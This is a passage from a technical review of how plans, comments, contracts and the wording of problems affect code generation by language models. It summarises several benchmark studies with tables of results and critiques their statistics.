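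The pattern reverses when the reasoning text is training data. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on worked solutions and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. Training on solutions with wrong answers lowered the average score only from 66.3% to 63.1%. Shuffling the reasoning steps lowered it to 56.1%, about 2 points above the model's average before training. The two findings are compatible because a model can learn a general way of working from thousands of examples even if their answers are wrong, while a plan in a prompt addresses one problem and its value depends on being right.

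### Classes in C# and Java

LiveCodeBench problems are self-contained puzzles, and a plan might matter less in ordinary software. Pan and colleagues therefore repeated the main test on RepoClassBench, where a model writes a whole class for an existing code repository. The class passes only if the repository compiles and the tests for that class succeed. Claude-Opus-4.7 wrote the comments, and the same four coders attempted 61 tasks in C# and 130 in Java.

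On the 72 Java tasks that Claude had solved, correct comments led to 41 gains and 16 losses across the four coders, a net gain of 8.7 points. On the 26 C# tasks it had solved, two coders gained four tasks each and the other two had no net change. Comments for a different task lowered the average scores by 9.0 points in Java and 4.9 in C#.

The effects have the same direction as on LiveCodeBench but are at most about half as large. Coders with their own comments solved fewer than 12% of the C# tasks, so their solve rate had little room to fall. A class in a repository also has to match the names and interfaces of the surrounding code, which a description of an algorithm may not include. The pooled result for Java is significant (p = 0.001), but the test treats four attempts at the same task as independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

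### Asking a model for better comments

If a correct block is worth 17 points, the next step is to have the coder write one, but the commenting habits of existing models don't show how. Pan and colleagues compared the comments of 88 models on LiveCodeBench and found no reliable link between commenting and pass@1. Gemini-2.5-Pro and OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B both solved about 81% of the problems, but comments made up 71.4% of Gemini's output and 0.1% of Nemotron's. In a smaller group of 13 models, the stronger ones more often explained why they had made a choice, but that correlation was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

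They then gave 14 models, including the four coders, nine different instructions about comments, and compared each instruction with direct generation, the benchmark's standard prompt. After correction for multiple comparisons, 14 of the 126 comparisons showed significant gains and 24 showed significant losses.

| Instruction | Models that gained | Models that lost | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
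| No comments | 0 | 4 | GPT-OSS-120B, +3.4 | Gemma-4-E4B-IT, −14.5 |
| Few, short comments | 0 | 3 | GPT-OSS-120B, +2.4 | Gemma-4-E4B-IT, −7.6 |
| Detailed comments before each major part | 4 | 2 | GPT-5.4-Nano, +5.8 | Gemma-4-E4B-IT, −11.5 |
| What the code does | 2 | 3 | GPT-OSS-120B, +5.2 | Llama-4-Maverick, −12.7 |
| Why each choice was made | 4 | 2 | MiMo-V2-Flash, +7.2 | CodeGeeX4-9B, −5.0 |
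| Both what and why | 2 | 0 | GPT-OSS-120B, +7.2 | CodeGeeX4-9B, −3.5 |
| Google's style guide | 0 | 3 | GPT-OSS-120B, +4.7 | Llama-4-Maverick, −6.8 |
| Block at the head of the program | 1 | 5 | DeepSeek-V3.2, +6.2 | GPT-OSS-120B, −13.7 |
| Reasoning in comments within the code | 1 | 2 | GPT-5.4-Nano, +5.2 | GPT-OSS-120B, −13.9 |

The counts include only significant changes, while the last two columns show the largest change in either direction, whether or not it was significant.

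The instruction to put a block at the head of the program is closest to plan-then-code prompting, and the planners had followed it. It lowered the average score of the 14 models by 3.5 points, but it raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 6.2 points and lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 13.7. An average over models therefore predicts very little about any one of them. A single result for a model also predicts little about how it will respond to a different instruction, since GPT-OSS-120B gained 7.2 points when asked to comment on both what the code does and why.

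Pan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of correct content, since a prompt can change how many comments a model writes but can't make it find an algorithm it would otherwise miss. This is a reasonable inference from the first half of their study, but for the nine instructions they measured only pass@1, length and the share of comments, not whether the comments were correct.

The limit of 4,096 tokens per answer may have caused some of the large losses. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini both lost 9 to 14 points with the last two instructions in the table. These models can reason before they answer, and if that reasoning counted toward the limit, an instruction that lengthened it could have cut some programs short.

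Among the four original coders, only Qwen3-8B gained significantly from any instruction. Detailed comments raised its score by 4.4 points, compared with an average gain of 18.1 from correct external blocks. The claim that self-written comments recover at most 24% of the external gain comes from these two figures, but they cover different problems, because the 18.1 points come only from problems the planner solved. Over all problems, external blocks raised Qwen3-8B's score by 15.0 points, so the comments recovered about 29% of that gain.

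The researchers also tested two planning prompts. One told the model to state the main difficulty, choose and justify an algorithm, list numbered steps and edge cases, and then write the code. The other split this into two calls, with the finished plan included in the second prompt. Testing both prompts on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-120B produced changes of +1.6, +1.9, −0.6 and +0.9 points, none significant. These models are much stronger than the four coders, so the changes aren't directly comparable with the 17.2 points that weaker models gained from external blocks. But the results are consistent with the small and mixed effects of self-written plans in Wang and colleagues' study.

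A model's own comments may still be useful. Five of the 14 models used more than 30% of their output for comments without being told to. When the prompt forbade comments, three of the five complied almost completely and lost 6.9, 13.6 and 14.5 points. The other two, Qwen3-235B and MiMo-V2-Flash, kept writing many comments, and their scores barely changed. For models that comment this heavily, direct generation already includes some planning.

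### Headings without a method

An instruction can also impose a structure without specifying how to fill it in. In *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary*, İşcan (2026) tested a long prompt instructing a model to treat its program as a scientific conjecture and look for tests that would refute it. He compared it with a version that kept only the section headings and with general programming advice of similar length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved between 95.1% and 96.9% of HumanEval+ problems in every condition, so close to the maximum that there was almost no room for the prompts to produce different scores.

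Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a model with 0.5 billion parameters, had far more room to improve. With eight attempts per problem, it solved 34.8% with no added instructions, 56.7% with the full prompt, 56.7% with the headings alone and 54.3% with the general advice. İşcan attributes the gain to structure because the method under the headings added nothing measurable. This comparison of two kinds of instruction doesn't show whether the model's reasoning was correct in either case.

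The gain itself is also open to doubt because the baseline is so low. With no added instructions, the model solved only 5.5% of the problems on a single attempt. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* gives 57.3% for the same model and benchmark, slightly more than the model achieved here in eight attempts with the full prompt. As with the low baselines in Jin and colleagues' study, the added text may mainly have got the model to answer in the expected form. Any of the three prompts could do that.

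## Stating inputs, outputs and types before the algorithm

A program can use the right algorithm and still fail because it doesn't follow what the problem specifies for its inputs or outputs. For example, it might print the answer when the tests expect a return value, or count positions from 0 when the problem counts them from 1.

The word "contract" comes from design by contract, a method that Bertrand Meyer developed for human programmers in the 1980s. A precondition P states what must be true of the input x, and a postcondition Q relates the output to the input. A program f satisfies the contract if

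$$P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, f(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

For a sorting function, the postcondition Q requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain the same elements as the input. Merge sort and bubble sort both satisfy this contract. If the contract omits the second requirement, a function that always returns an empty list also satisfies it.

A contract could prevent several common errors:

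| Error | What the coder might do | Clause that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong return type | Print "yes" or "no" | Return a boolean and print nothing |
| Misread input format | Expect one number per line | Line 1 holds n, and line 2 holds n integers |
| Index base | Give position 0 for the first item | Positions start at 1 |
| Empty input | Crash when taking the maximum | For an empty list, return None |
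| Output wording | Return "Not found" | Return exactly "NO" |

These clauses are short, but whoever writes them has to know the details. A model that writes its own contract can take those details from the problem text, but it has to guess any that the text omits.

### Contracts that the model writes itself

A plan in the SCoT format starts with the inputs and outputs, including their types. Li and colleagues expected that writing these lines would make the model analyse the request before working out the steps. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that checks an array for duplicates. Its program printed a message when the input and output lines were missing, but returned True or False when they were included.

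Cases like this had little effect on the overall scores. The table gives ChatGPT's pass@1 in percent with each plan format.

| Plan format | HumanEval | MBPP | MBCPP (C++) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 53.29 | 41.83 | 53.51 |
| Chain of thought with inputs and outputs | 55.67 | 43.36 | 54.79 |
| SCoT without inputs and outputs | 59.65 | 46.13 | 56.61 |
| SCoT | 60.64 | 46.98 | 57.06 |

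Removing the input and output lines from SCoT lowered scores by 0.45 to 0.99 percentage points. Chain of thought scored 1.3 to 2.4 points higher with the lines added, but that variant probably also generated its code at a lower temperature, which may explain part of the gain. Li and colleagues report that the lines improve results by up to 6.37%, but no comparison in their results matches that figure. The largest relative gain from adding the lines to the rest of SCoT is 1.8%.

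A self-written contract cannot supply a requirement that the prompt leaves out. Another problem in their prompts, from MBPP, asks for a function that finds sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore. The model wrote that the output is a list of strings, which is a sensible reading, but MBPP's tests expect the string "Found a match!" or "Not matched!". Nothing in the prompt indicated this, so the output line committed the code to the wrong return type.

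More recent plan formats also begin with inputs and outputs. One example is *CoRe-Code* (Dou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which splits the work between a planner and a coder. Before any extra training, this arrangement raised the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by 0.8 to 2.7 points on four benchmarks. The paper does not report a test of the inputs and outputs alone.

*Better Specifications, Better Code* (Gidey, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much larger test of contracts without an algorithm. In the paper's system, CG², a model first writes a contract in JSON, a text format with named fields. The contract has four parts: the interface, which includes how to call the program; the preconditions; the postconditions; and the invariants, which are properties that must stay true during the computation.

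Each clause in the last three parts has a machine-readable expression and a plain-language description. The coder then receives the original task and the contract.

Gidey and colleagues tested five models on 1,007 TACO problems about strings, graphs, trees and constructions. Each model wrote one program per problem under each condition, choosing the most likely token at each step. The table gives the number of problems solved.

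| Model | Direct | Own contract | Contract from fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned, then checked | Total gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 147 | 157 | 168 | 180 | 3.3 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 181 | 188 | 206 | 212 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 157 | 160 | 167 | 178 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 159 | 163 | 171 | 175 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 198 | 199 | 207 | 213 | 1.5 |

All five models solved more problems with their own contracts, but the gains were only 1 to 10 problems (0.10 to 0.99 percentage points), each small enough to be chance. By the usual approximation for McNemar's test, the largest gain, 10 problems, is significant only if the contracts changed the result on at most 26 problems. For comparison, a later step in the same experiment changed 52 results for that model, although it left many contracts untouched.

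### What better contracts add

The larger gains came after Gidey and colleagues trained the models to write contracts. GPT-4o-mini wrote contracts for 3,714 other TACO problems, and then a program from each contract. The researchers dropped every contract whose program failed every test, and two of them reviewed the rest by hand, which left 2,165 examples. They used these to train a small set of weights added to each model, and switched those weights off when the model wrote code, so that the coder was the same in every condition.

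In the last condition, the fine-tuned model also compared its contract with the task and tried up to five times to repair any defect it found. It did this without running any code.

Across the five models, self-written contracts added 25 solved problems, fine-tuning another 52, and checking another 39. These 116 problems amount to a gain of 2.3 percentage points over 5,035 attempts. Gidey and colleagues also report the totals as relative gains of 7.6% to 22.4%, from direct scores of 15% to 20%.

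Checking led to 112 newly solved problems but also 73 regressions, and the change was not statistically significant for any single model. Pooling the five models gives a p-value of about 0.005, but this overstates the evidence because they all worked on the same problems.

The experiment has no condition in which the model writes a plan or restates the task, so it can't show whether the contract's form matters or whether any second look at the problem would help as much. The model writing the contract also received known details of the interface, while Gidey and colleagues describe the direct prompt as containing only the task. If the task text did not already include those details, the details could explain part of the gain.

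A test of the contract's separate parts leaves the same question open. Qwen3.5-27B solved 198 problems directly, 213 with the complete contract, 211 with only the postconditions, 208 with only the preconditions, and 204 with only the invariants. These differences are too small to rank the parts. The interface stayed in the prompt every time and was not tested alone, although it is the part most likely to prevent a wrong return type or a misread input.

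The researchers then judged the final contracts by hand and sorted them by their most serious defect. An incorrect clause contradicts the task or adds a restriction that the task doesn't include. A vague clause might require "the correct result" without defining it. A contract with a missing clause leaves out an important requirement. In the last group, a clause's expression doesn't match its description. The table combines the results for the five models.

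| Contract | Number | Programs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,560 | 30.7% |
| Incorrect clause | 1,374 | 15.4% |
| Missing clause | 1,259 | 13.5% |
| Vague clause | 634 | 12.1% |
| Expression and description disagree | 176 | 10.8% |

Even after fine-tuning and repair, fewer than a third of the contracts were correct. Programs written from correct contracts passed about twice as often as the others, but this may be partly because easy problems are easier both to describe and to solve. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite wrote the fewest correct contracts of the five models and had the highest pass rate with them, which would fit this explanation if its correct contracts were mainly for the easiest problems. The paper does not give direct scores for the same groups of problems. These would help separate the effect of a correct contract from that of an easy problem.

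In one problem, an error in the contract carried over into the code. The task was to add up a quantity over all contiguous segments of a sequence. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's own contract described this correctly in words, but its expression computed the quantity only once. The program repeated the mistake and failed. The same coder solved the problem when given the fine-tuned contract, which had the right expression. Direct generation had also failed, so the faulty contract did not break a working solution.

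Models are also poor at finding such defects. Two researchers judged that 481 of Qwen3.5-27B's 1,007 fine-tuned contracts needed repair. The model's check flagged 296 of these, but also 211 of the 526 that didn't need repair. After the repairs, the researchers rated only 426 contracts as correct. Either the repairs broke more contracts than they fixed, or the researchers applied a stricter standard the second time.

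### Details the model could not have inferred

A contract supplied from outside can contain facts that the problem text lacks. The simplest example is a function signature, the line of code that gives a function's name and parameters. In an older experiment, *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* (2025), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues measured how much a signature helps. They took 221 Python functions from open-source projects and reduced each prompt to a description of the function's purpose. They then tested all 32 combinations of five additions: the signature, two input-output examples, a list of available packages, an instruction to think step by step, and the role of a careful developer.

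GPT-4o did best with the signature and examples together, at 57.5%, and worst with the step-by-step instruction alone, at 47.1%. These were the extremes of 32 prompts, so the typical effect of adding an element was smaller than this gap of about 10 points. In a regression over all the combinations, the signature had a significant positive effect for GPT-4o, Llama3-70B and the 22-billion-parameter Mistral-Small. The examples also had a significant positive effect for GPT-4o and Llama3-70B. The other three elements had no significant effect on any of the models.

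The signature seems to have helped by preventing type errors. Without it, GPT-4o and Llama3 more often produced programs that stopped with a type error, mainly because they got the number or order of the function's arguments wrong. A larger share of the failed programs ran to the end and gave a wrong answer when the models had the signature. The function name in the signature can't explain the gain, because the test software renamed each generated function to the expected name.

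Once the signature was in the prompt, other elements added little. The examples and the step-by-step instruction together raised GPT-4o's score by only 0.1 points. This is one reason to expect little gain from self-written contracts on HumanEval, where every prompt already has a signature and most have examples.

These models are now about two years old, and current ones would probably solve more of the tasks. They would still have to guess any details missing from the prompt, such as that the caller passes a file path and then a limit, although they would guess better.

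### Narrow languages

The form of a contract matters more when the target language is unusual. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, April 2026) tested this with Joern, a tool that turns source code into a searchable graph. Users query the graph in CPGQL, a language that models have rarely seen in training. In one condition, the model wrote the query using a language reference and examples. In the other, it filled in a JSON form with a few typed fields, and hand-written software turned the form into a query.

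When asked to trace user input to a database call in the method `processOrder`, the model fills in the form with a data-flow query as the type, a parameter of `processOrder` as the source and a call named `execute` as the destination. The model still has to infer that `execute` is the relevant call, but it doesn't have to write any CPGQL.

The table gives the percentage of attempts that returned the right result. Both conditions allowed up to three attempts, with error messages in between.

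| Model | Free query | Typed fields | Change | Forms that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0 | 55.0 | +25.0 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 43.3 | 58.3 | +15.0 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0 | 35.0 | +5.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.7 | 35.0 | +3.3 | 65.0 |

Nearly all the free queries ran, so their main fault was searching for the wrong thing. With the typed fields, Qwen2.5 72B got nine more correct results, eight of them on data-flow questions, for which the form has explicit source and destination fields.

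The small models often failed to fill in the form correctly. Their forms that ran gave the right result 54% and 66% of the time, about as often as for the large models. The format itself therefore seems to have been a large part of their difficulty, though their valid forms may have been for the easier questions. Software that restricts a model to tokens that fit the form could reduce this difficulty.

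The test had only 20 questions, each asked three times, so the gain of 25 points is equivalent to five questions. Unlike in the CG² experiment, the model no longer had to write the code, because the conversion software contained correct CPGQL for every type of question in the test. The result is good evidence for using such software where someone can build it, but weak evidence that stating types in a prompt makes a model write better code.

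Guo and Huang (2026), in *Construction Contracts for Generated Embedded Domain-Specific Language Programs*, had the model write code in OpenQASM 3, a language for quantum circuits, and varied the text of the contract. Their "construction contract" lists a circuit's operations, the terms each one covers and the parameter it uses. It has no preconditions or postconditions, so it is closer to a plan than to the contracts above.

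The researchers fine-tuned two versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write circuits, one with contracts in the training prompts and the other with a placeholder in the same position. The table shows what percentage of 100 circuits for optimization problems fully matched a reference in structure.

| Text in the contract's position | Trained with contracts | Trained with placeholder |
|---|---|---|
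| Placeholder | 46 | 55 |
| Contract predicted from the task | 78 | 42 |
| Reference contract | 87 | 45 |
| Reference contract, parameters renamed | 53 | – |
| Reference contract, groups of terms broken up | 40 | – |
| Random characters of the same length | 27 | – |
| Contract for another circuit | 13 | – |

The predicted contract raised the score of the model that had learned to use one by 32 points and lowered the other model's by 13. Tests with corrupted contracts show that the first model was using the content, because a valid contract for a different circuit did far more harm than a placeholder. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' results from putting comments for the wrong problem before a program.

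The 32-point gain overstates the practical benefit, because the contract-trained model did worse with a placeholder than the model trained with placeholders. Compared with the latter, the gain was 23 points. Of the 100 circuits, 80 were variants of problems in the training data. On the other 20, the score rose from 35% to 60%, and the confidence interval for that gain runs from 0 to 50 points.

The same method failed on a second family of circuits. The model matched the reference structure in 2% to 4% of cases under every condition, including when it was given the reference contract. With that contract, 55% of its circuits were valid OpenQASM, compared with 81% for a model that had never seen a contract. The contract did not limit the number of parameters, and the model produced more than twice as many as the reference circuits had. This may be one reason for the failure, but the experiment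 did not test a contract with such a limit.

Most people who put a contract in a prompt use a model that was not trained on that contract format. The 13-point loss is a limited warning for them, because it comes from a small, specialised model that had learned to expect a placeholder in that position. A large general-purpose model should be better at using an unfamiliar format.

### Plans in statically typed languages

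If stating types helps, the programming language might matter too. In a statically typed language such as Java, the compiler checks types before the program runs. In a dynamically typed language such as Python, a type error may appear only while the program is running. Jin and colleagues gave six coders plans from GPT-5-Mini and conclude that plans help more in statically typed languages, with an average gain of 7.03 points, compared with 4.54 in dynamically typed ones.

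The scores in their own tables give a smaller difference, 6.8 points against 5.3. The table shows each language's average gain from a plan, in percentage points.

| Statically typed | Gain | Dynamically typed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | +11.7 | Ruby | +11.9 |
| C# | +11.5 | JavaScript | +7.1 |
| Scala | +8.8 | Perl | +2.9 |
| TypeScript | +7.3 | PHP | +2.9 |
| Kotlin | +6.0 | Python | +1.7 |
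| Java | +5.0 | | |
| Go | −2.9 | | |
| Average | +6.8 | Average | +5.3 |

The languages within each group differ far more than the two group averages do. Ruby, which is dynamically typed, gained the most, and Go, which is statically typed, is the only language where plans lowered the average score. If the languages are treated as a sample, the 1.5-point difference between the groups has a standard error of about 2.7 points. Each language has only about 80 problems, so a single problem moves a score by about 1.25 points.

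The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between JavaScript and TypeScript, which is essentially JavaScript with types added. Plans raised scores by almost the same amount in both, 7.1 points in JavaScript and 7.3 in TypeScript.

Five of the six coders gained more, or lost less, in the statically typed group. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was the exception, gaining 3.4 points in that group and 8.3 in the dynamically typed group. GPT-5 lost 0.5 points in the statically typed group and 4.0 in the dynamically typed group. Since all the coders received the same plans for the same problems, their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

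SCoT plans state the types of inputs and outputs, so if types caused the difference, it should be larger with SCoT than with ordinary plans. It was slightly smaller, with gains of 5.7 and 4.5 points.

Jin and colleagues' explanation would also fit the opposite result. They argue that type rules leave less uncertainty about the program and that structured plans make good use of those rules. But for the Python benchmarks, they argue that plans help most when uncertainty is high, which implies that the dynamically typed languages should have gained more. A simpler reason to expect little from stating types here is that a signature in a statically typed language normally declares them already.

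### When to write a contract

A contract is most useful when the coder would otherwise have to guess the interface. The coder has to guess when the interface is implicit, as when existing code will call a function in a way the request doesn't describe. The MBPP benchmark poses the same problem when function signatures are left out. The coder also has to guess when the interface is unusual, as with the fields of a little-known query tool, because habits from more common languages are a poor guide.

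When the interface is strict, a contract that repeats the exact output format just before the code may help, even if the problem text already specifies that format. The coder can still overlook a detail, and a grader that compares output character by character gives no credit for output that is almost right. None of these studies tested such contracts separately.

Copying the inputs, outputs and types from the calling code, documentation or tests is better than having the model infer them. If nobody knows them, the model's own description of them can still be worth reading before it writes any code, because a wrong return type is easier to spot in one line than in a finished program.

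A prompt with a good signature and a few examples already contains most of the contract. In the problem about the second smallest element, for example, the case [1, 1] shows that repeated values don't count. Writing this rule down adds little if the model has understood the case, and if it hasn't, it will probably write the wrong rule. Even a correct rule doesn't guarantee correct code, since Jin and colleagues found that smaller coding models still mishandled types and boundary cases when given a plan.

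## When a plan hides or overrides details of the problem

A plan restates the problem and can lose details in the process. Problem texts contain many surface cues, such as function and parameter names, sample answers, exact output strings, and phrases that usually go with a particular algorithm. When a model codes from a plan, the plan's wording also influences the code, and it comes later in the prompt and resembles a program more than the problem text does.

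This suggests an explanation for some regressions:

1. The problem text contains a detail that the tests depend on.
2. The planner describes a solution in its own words and changes the detail or leaves it out.
3. The coder implements the plan.
4. The program has the right algorithm but fails because the detail is wrong or missing.

A concrete plan is more likely than an abstract one to hide or override details of the problem. For example, "Append `delimiter` before every item except the first" commits the coder to a parameter name that may differ from the one in the function signature, while "Put the separator between neighbouring items" leaves the name to the signature.

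What happens to the detail depends on what the coder receives:

- If the coder receives only the plan, any detail missing from the plan is gone.
- If it receives both texts, the detail is still there, but the plan may outweigh it.
- If the two texts disagree, the code can match only one of them, and that may be the plan.

All of this assumes that models use surface cues in the first place.

### Names, keywords and examples

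Early code models relied heavily on such cues. In *A Simple, Yet Effective Approach to Finding Biases in Code Generation*, Mouselinos, Malinowski and Michalewski (2023) altered HumanEval and MBPP problems by replacing the function name with `func`, removing keywords that a reader could recover from the rest of the text, or removing the examples. The table gives pass@1 in percent for Codex and for CodeGen, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

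| Change to the problem text | Codex, HumanEval | Codex, MBPP | CodeGen, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 60.1 | 26.1 |
| Function name replaced | 44.5 | 57.9 | 18.2 |
| One keyword removed | 36.0 | 56.0 | 18.4 |
| All such keywords removed | 37.1 | 52.1 | 13.9 |
| Examples removed | 41.4 | 48.8 | 20.4 |
| Name replaced and keywords removed | 24.2 | 47.2 | 11.5 |

Across all the models, replacing the function name lowered scores by 19% on average relative to the original, and replacing the name and removing the keywords lowered them by about 40%. In one case, InCoder wrote a correct double loop for a function called `pairs_sum_to_zero`. After the researchers replaced the name and removed the examples, it wrote a program that called `sum` on each number in the list separately and checked whether the result was zero, although the requirement that two elements add up to zero was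 still in the description.

The problem seemed to shrink as models improved. In *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems*, Shirafuji, Watanobe and colleagues (2023) reformatted and modified 40 introductory problems from Aizu Online Judge, a programming practice site. Superficial changes affected Codex and CodeGen, and random variable names clearly lowered Codex's score. InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained further with human feedback, scored about the same regardless of formatting.

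### Vaguer problem texts

Wording still affects newer models' results, but how much depends on the benchmark. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, on altered versions of HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. The table gives the average change in pass@1 in percentage points, calculated from the ten models' scores.

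| Change to the problem text | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Vaguer words and names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| One requirement removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Typos and formatting noise | −1.1 | −0.4 |

A further test on HumanEval measured the effects of wording and function names separately. Rewording the description but keeping the function name lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and changing the name as well lowered them by another 3.2. (These averages are calculated from the scores because the published differences for DeepSeek-Coder-33B don't match its scores.) The effects varied considerably between models. Claude Sonnet 4's score didn't drop with the new wording but fell 7.3 points when the names changed too, while StarCoder2-15B's fell 11.0 points with the new wording and barely fell further with the new names.

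Part of the loss may have little to do with understanding the problem. With vaguer wording and names, GPT-5-mini's score fell by 7.3 points, and the share of its programs that ran at all fell by 6.1 points.

Akli and colleagues attribute the small effects on LiveCodeBench to repetition. A HumanEval problem is a signature and a short comment, so each detail usually appears once. A contest problem has a description, a list of constraints, an input and output format and several worked samples, so a detail missing from one part may still appear in another. This explanation is plausible, but the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in how likely the models are to have seen the solutions during training. Even on LiveCodeBench, GPT-5-mini's score fell by 4.0 points, or about 42 problems, when one requirement was missing.

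If repetition is the reason, a plan that replaces the problem text is riskiest when it condenses several overlapping descriptions into one, because the coder then can't recover a missing detail from a sample or format line.

### When the coder sees only the plan

Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied three multi-agent systems in *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap*. In these systems, separate calls to a language model plan, write and test a program. The researchers reworded problems that a system could solve, keeping the meaning, until the system failed all ten attempts or the search reached its limit. One system, PairCoder, succeeded when asked for a program to return "the n-th Fibonacci number" but failed when asked for "the n-th number in the Fibonacci sequence".

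Such rewordings lowered pass@10 by 7.9% to 83.3% in relative terms. The largest drop was from 15.2% to 2.4%, or 12.7 percentage points. Because the search was designed to find wordings that caused failure, these figures are close to the worst case, and an ordinary rewording would lower pass@10 much less.

The researchers then examined 150 of the failures by hand. In 113 of them, the plan was logically sound but the code did not implement it correctly. They attribute this partly to the coder losing requirements that were implicit in the original request and that the planner did not write down. This is consistent with their equations, in which the coder works from the plan's steps alone.

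In one HumanEval problem, "remove duplicates" means deleting every value that occurs more than once, so [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 3, 4]. The planner correctly repeated the phrase but left out the details that settled its meaning. The coder gave it the more common meaning and kept one copy of each value, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4].

Lyu and colleagues labelled where the code in these failures departed from the intended behaviour, but the labels don't show how many of the programs would have passed if the coder had been able to reread the original request.

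### When the plan outweighs the problem text

Many experiments keep the original problem in the prompt when they add a plan. Wang and colleagues always gave the coding model the problem and the benchmark's output instructions along with the plan. Many models still did worse with their own plans, so the cause must be something other than missing text, such as a wrong algorithm or the model following the plan over the problem statement.

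Tian and Zhang (2024), in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, offer some evidence that a prompt can lose influence even while it remains in the model's context. They measured attention, the weights a transformer uses to combine information from earlier tokens. In five code models, the share of last-layer attention on the prompt fell as the model wrote more code. A plan puts more text between the problem and the end of the program, so it could weaken the prompt's influence further, but the researchers measured the decline with code, not plans.

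A falling share of attention is not proof of harm, since a model needs to look at its own code too. The stronger evidence comes from increasing the prompt's influence. At each step, Tian and Zhang calculated the model's scores for the next token twice, once with the full prompt and once with the chosen part of the prompt masked. They then exaggerated the difference:

$$F(\omega) = F_{\text{masked}} + \omega\,(F_{\text{full}} - F_{\text{masked}})$$

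Setting ω = 1 gives ordinary generation, and a larger ω amplifies the effect of the masked text. The method raised pass@1 in 35 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 12.9 points. On HumanEval, the average gain was 1.1 points for the shortest third of the prompts and 11.7 for the longest third, which fits the idea that models overlook details in long prompts.

The main results overstate the method's benefit, because the method ran only after a first program had failed a test and so could never replace a correct program with a wrong one. Without that restriction, the average gain on HumanEval was 4.7 points. The six models were also older, with at most 33 billion parameters.

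Plans can clearly outweigh the problem text in extreme cases. In an experiment by Pan and colleagues, comments written for a different problem lowered scores by about 21 points, even though the coders still had the full text of the correct problem. It is less clear whether an ordinary, relevant plan overrides details such as a single name or output string.

### The "delimeter" case

The best example of a plan that contradicts the text comes from Miller, who had a larger model plan for a smaller one. One HumanEval problem requires a function that inserts a number between every two neighbouring items of a list. Its signature misspells the word "delimiter", which Miller describes as intentional:

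```python
def intersperse(numbers: List[int], delimeter: int) -> List[int]:
```

The coder solved this problem without help. When the larger model wrote a plan, it corrected the spelling, and the resulting code no longer matched the signature. Miller does not print the failed program, but it probably looked something like this:

```python
def intersperse(numbers: List[int], delimeter: int) -> List[int]:
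    result = []
    for i, number in enumerate(numbers):
        if i > 0:
            result.append(delimiter)
        result.append(number)
    return result
```

The algorithm is right. For the list [1, 2, 3] and the number 4, the program should return [1, 4, 2, 4, 3]. Instead, it stores the 1 and then stops with an error because the variable `delimiter` is undefined.

If the coder had changed the spelling everywhere, the function would have worked for the examples in the problem, which pass their arguments by position. But Miller's software removed any repeated signature from the model's answer and extracted the function body, so a corrected name in the body would not have matched the misspelled one in the original signature. Even a consistent correction fails if other code calls the function with the keyword argument `delimeter=4`.

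The planner reasonably corrected the spelling, as a human editor would, and the change failed the tests only because a name in code is part of the interface. A planner could cause the same failure by correcting an unusual capital letter or adding a missing full stop in an output string.

Miller attributed only this one of the 15 regressions to a changed name. The case shows that the mechanism can occur, but not that it is common.

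### Abstract and concrete plans

The available evidence mostly suggests that concrete plans work better than more abstract ones, at least when the plan is correct, even though concrete plans might hide useful cues.

In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) came close to testing this. GPT-4.1 turned each problem's reference solution into a detailed, step-by-step description, and a smaller model condensed that into summaries of 10 to 200 words. These texts replaced the original description and its examples, but the model writing the code still received the function signature. The table shows pass@1 in percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on HumanEval and on ParEval-OMP, a set of 60 parallel programming problems in C++.

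| Text given with the signature | HumanEval | ParEval-OMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 | 48.3 |
| Summary of up to 50 words | 79.9 | – |
| Summary of up to 200 words | 92.1 | 80.0 |
| Full step-by-step description | 86.0 | 96.7 |
| Original problem description | 86.6 | 66.7 |

The signature alone was enough to solve more than a quarter of the problems in HumanEval and almost half of those in ParEval-OMP. A name such as `prefixSum`, with the types of its arguments, can give a model most of the information it needs. The signature stayed in place throughout the experiment, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a plan hides it.

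On HumanEval, the full description did about as well as the original text, so replacing the original wording did no overall harm when the replacement was complete. But the 50-word summary scored 6.7 points (11 problems) below the original text, and a random 80% of the full description's paragraphs averaged 74.7%, compared with 86.0% for the whole description.

On ParEval-OMP, more detailed descriptions improved results by up to 30 points. But these descriptions are a best case, because they came from working solutions and the researchers edited or regenerated 19 of the 60 to meet a pass-rate target with the same coder. A planner that has only the problem text can't produce descriptions this way, and its concrete statements are more likely to be wrong.

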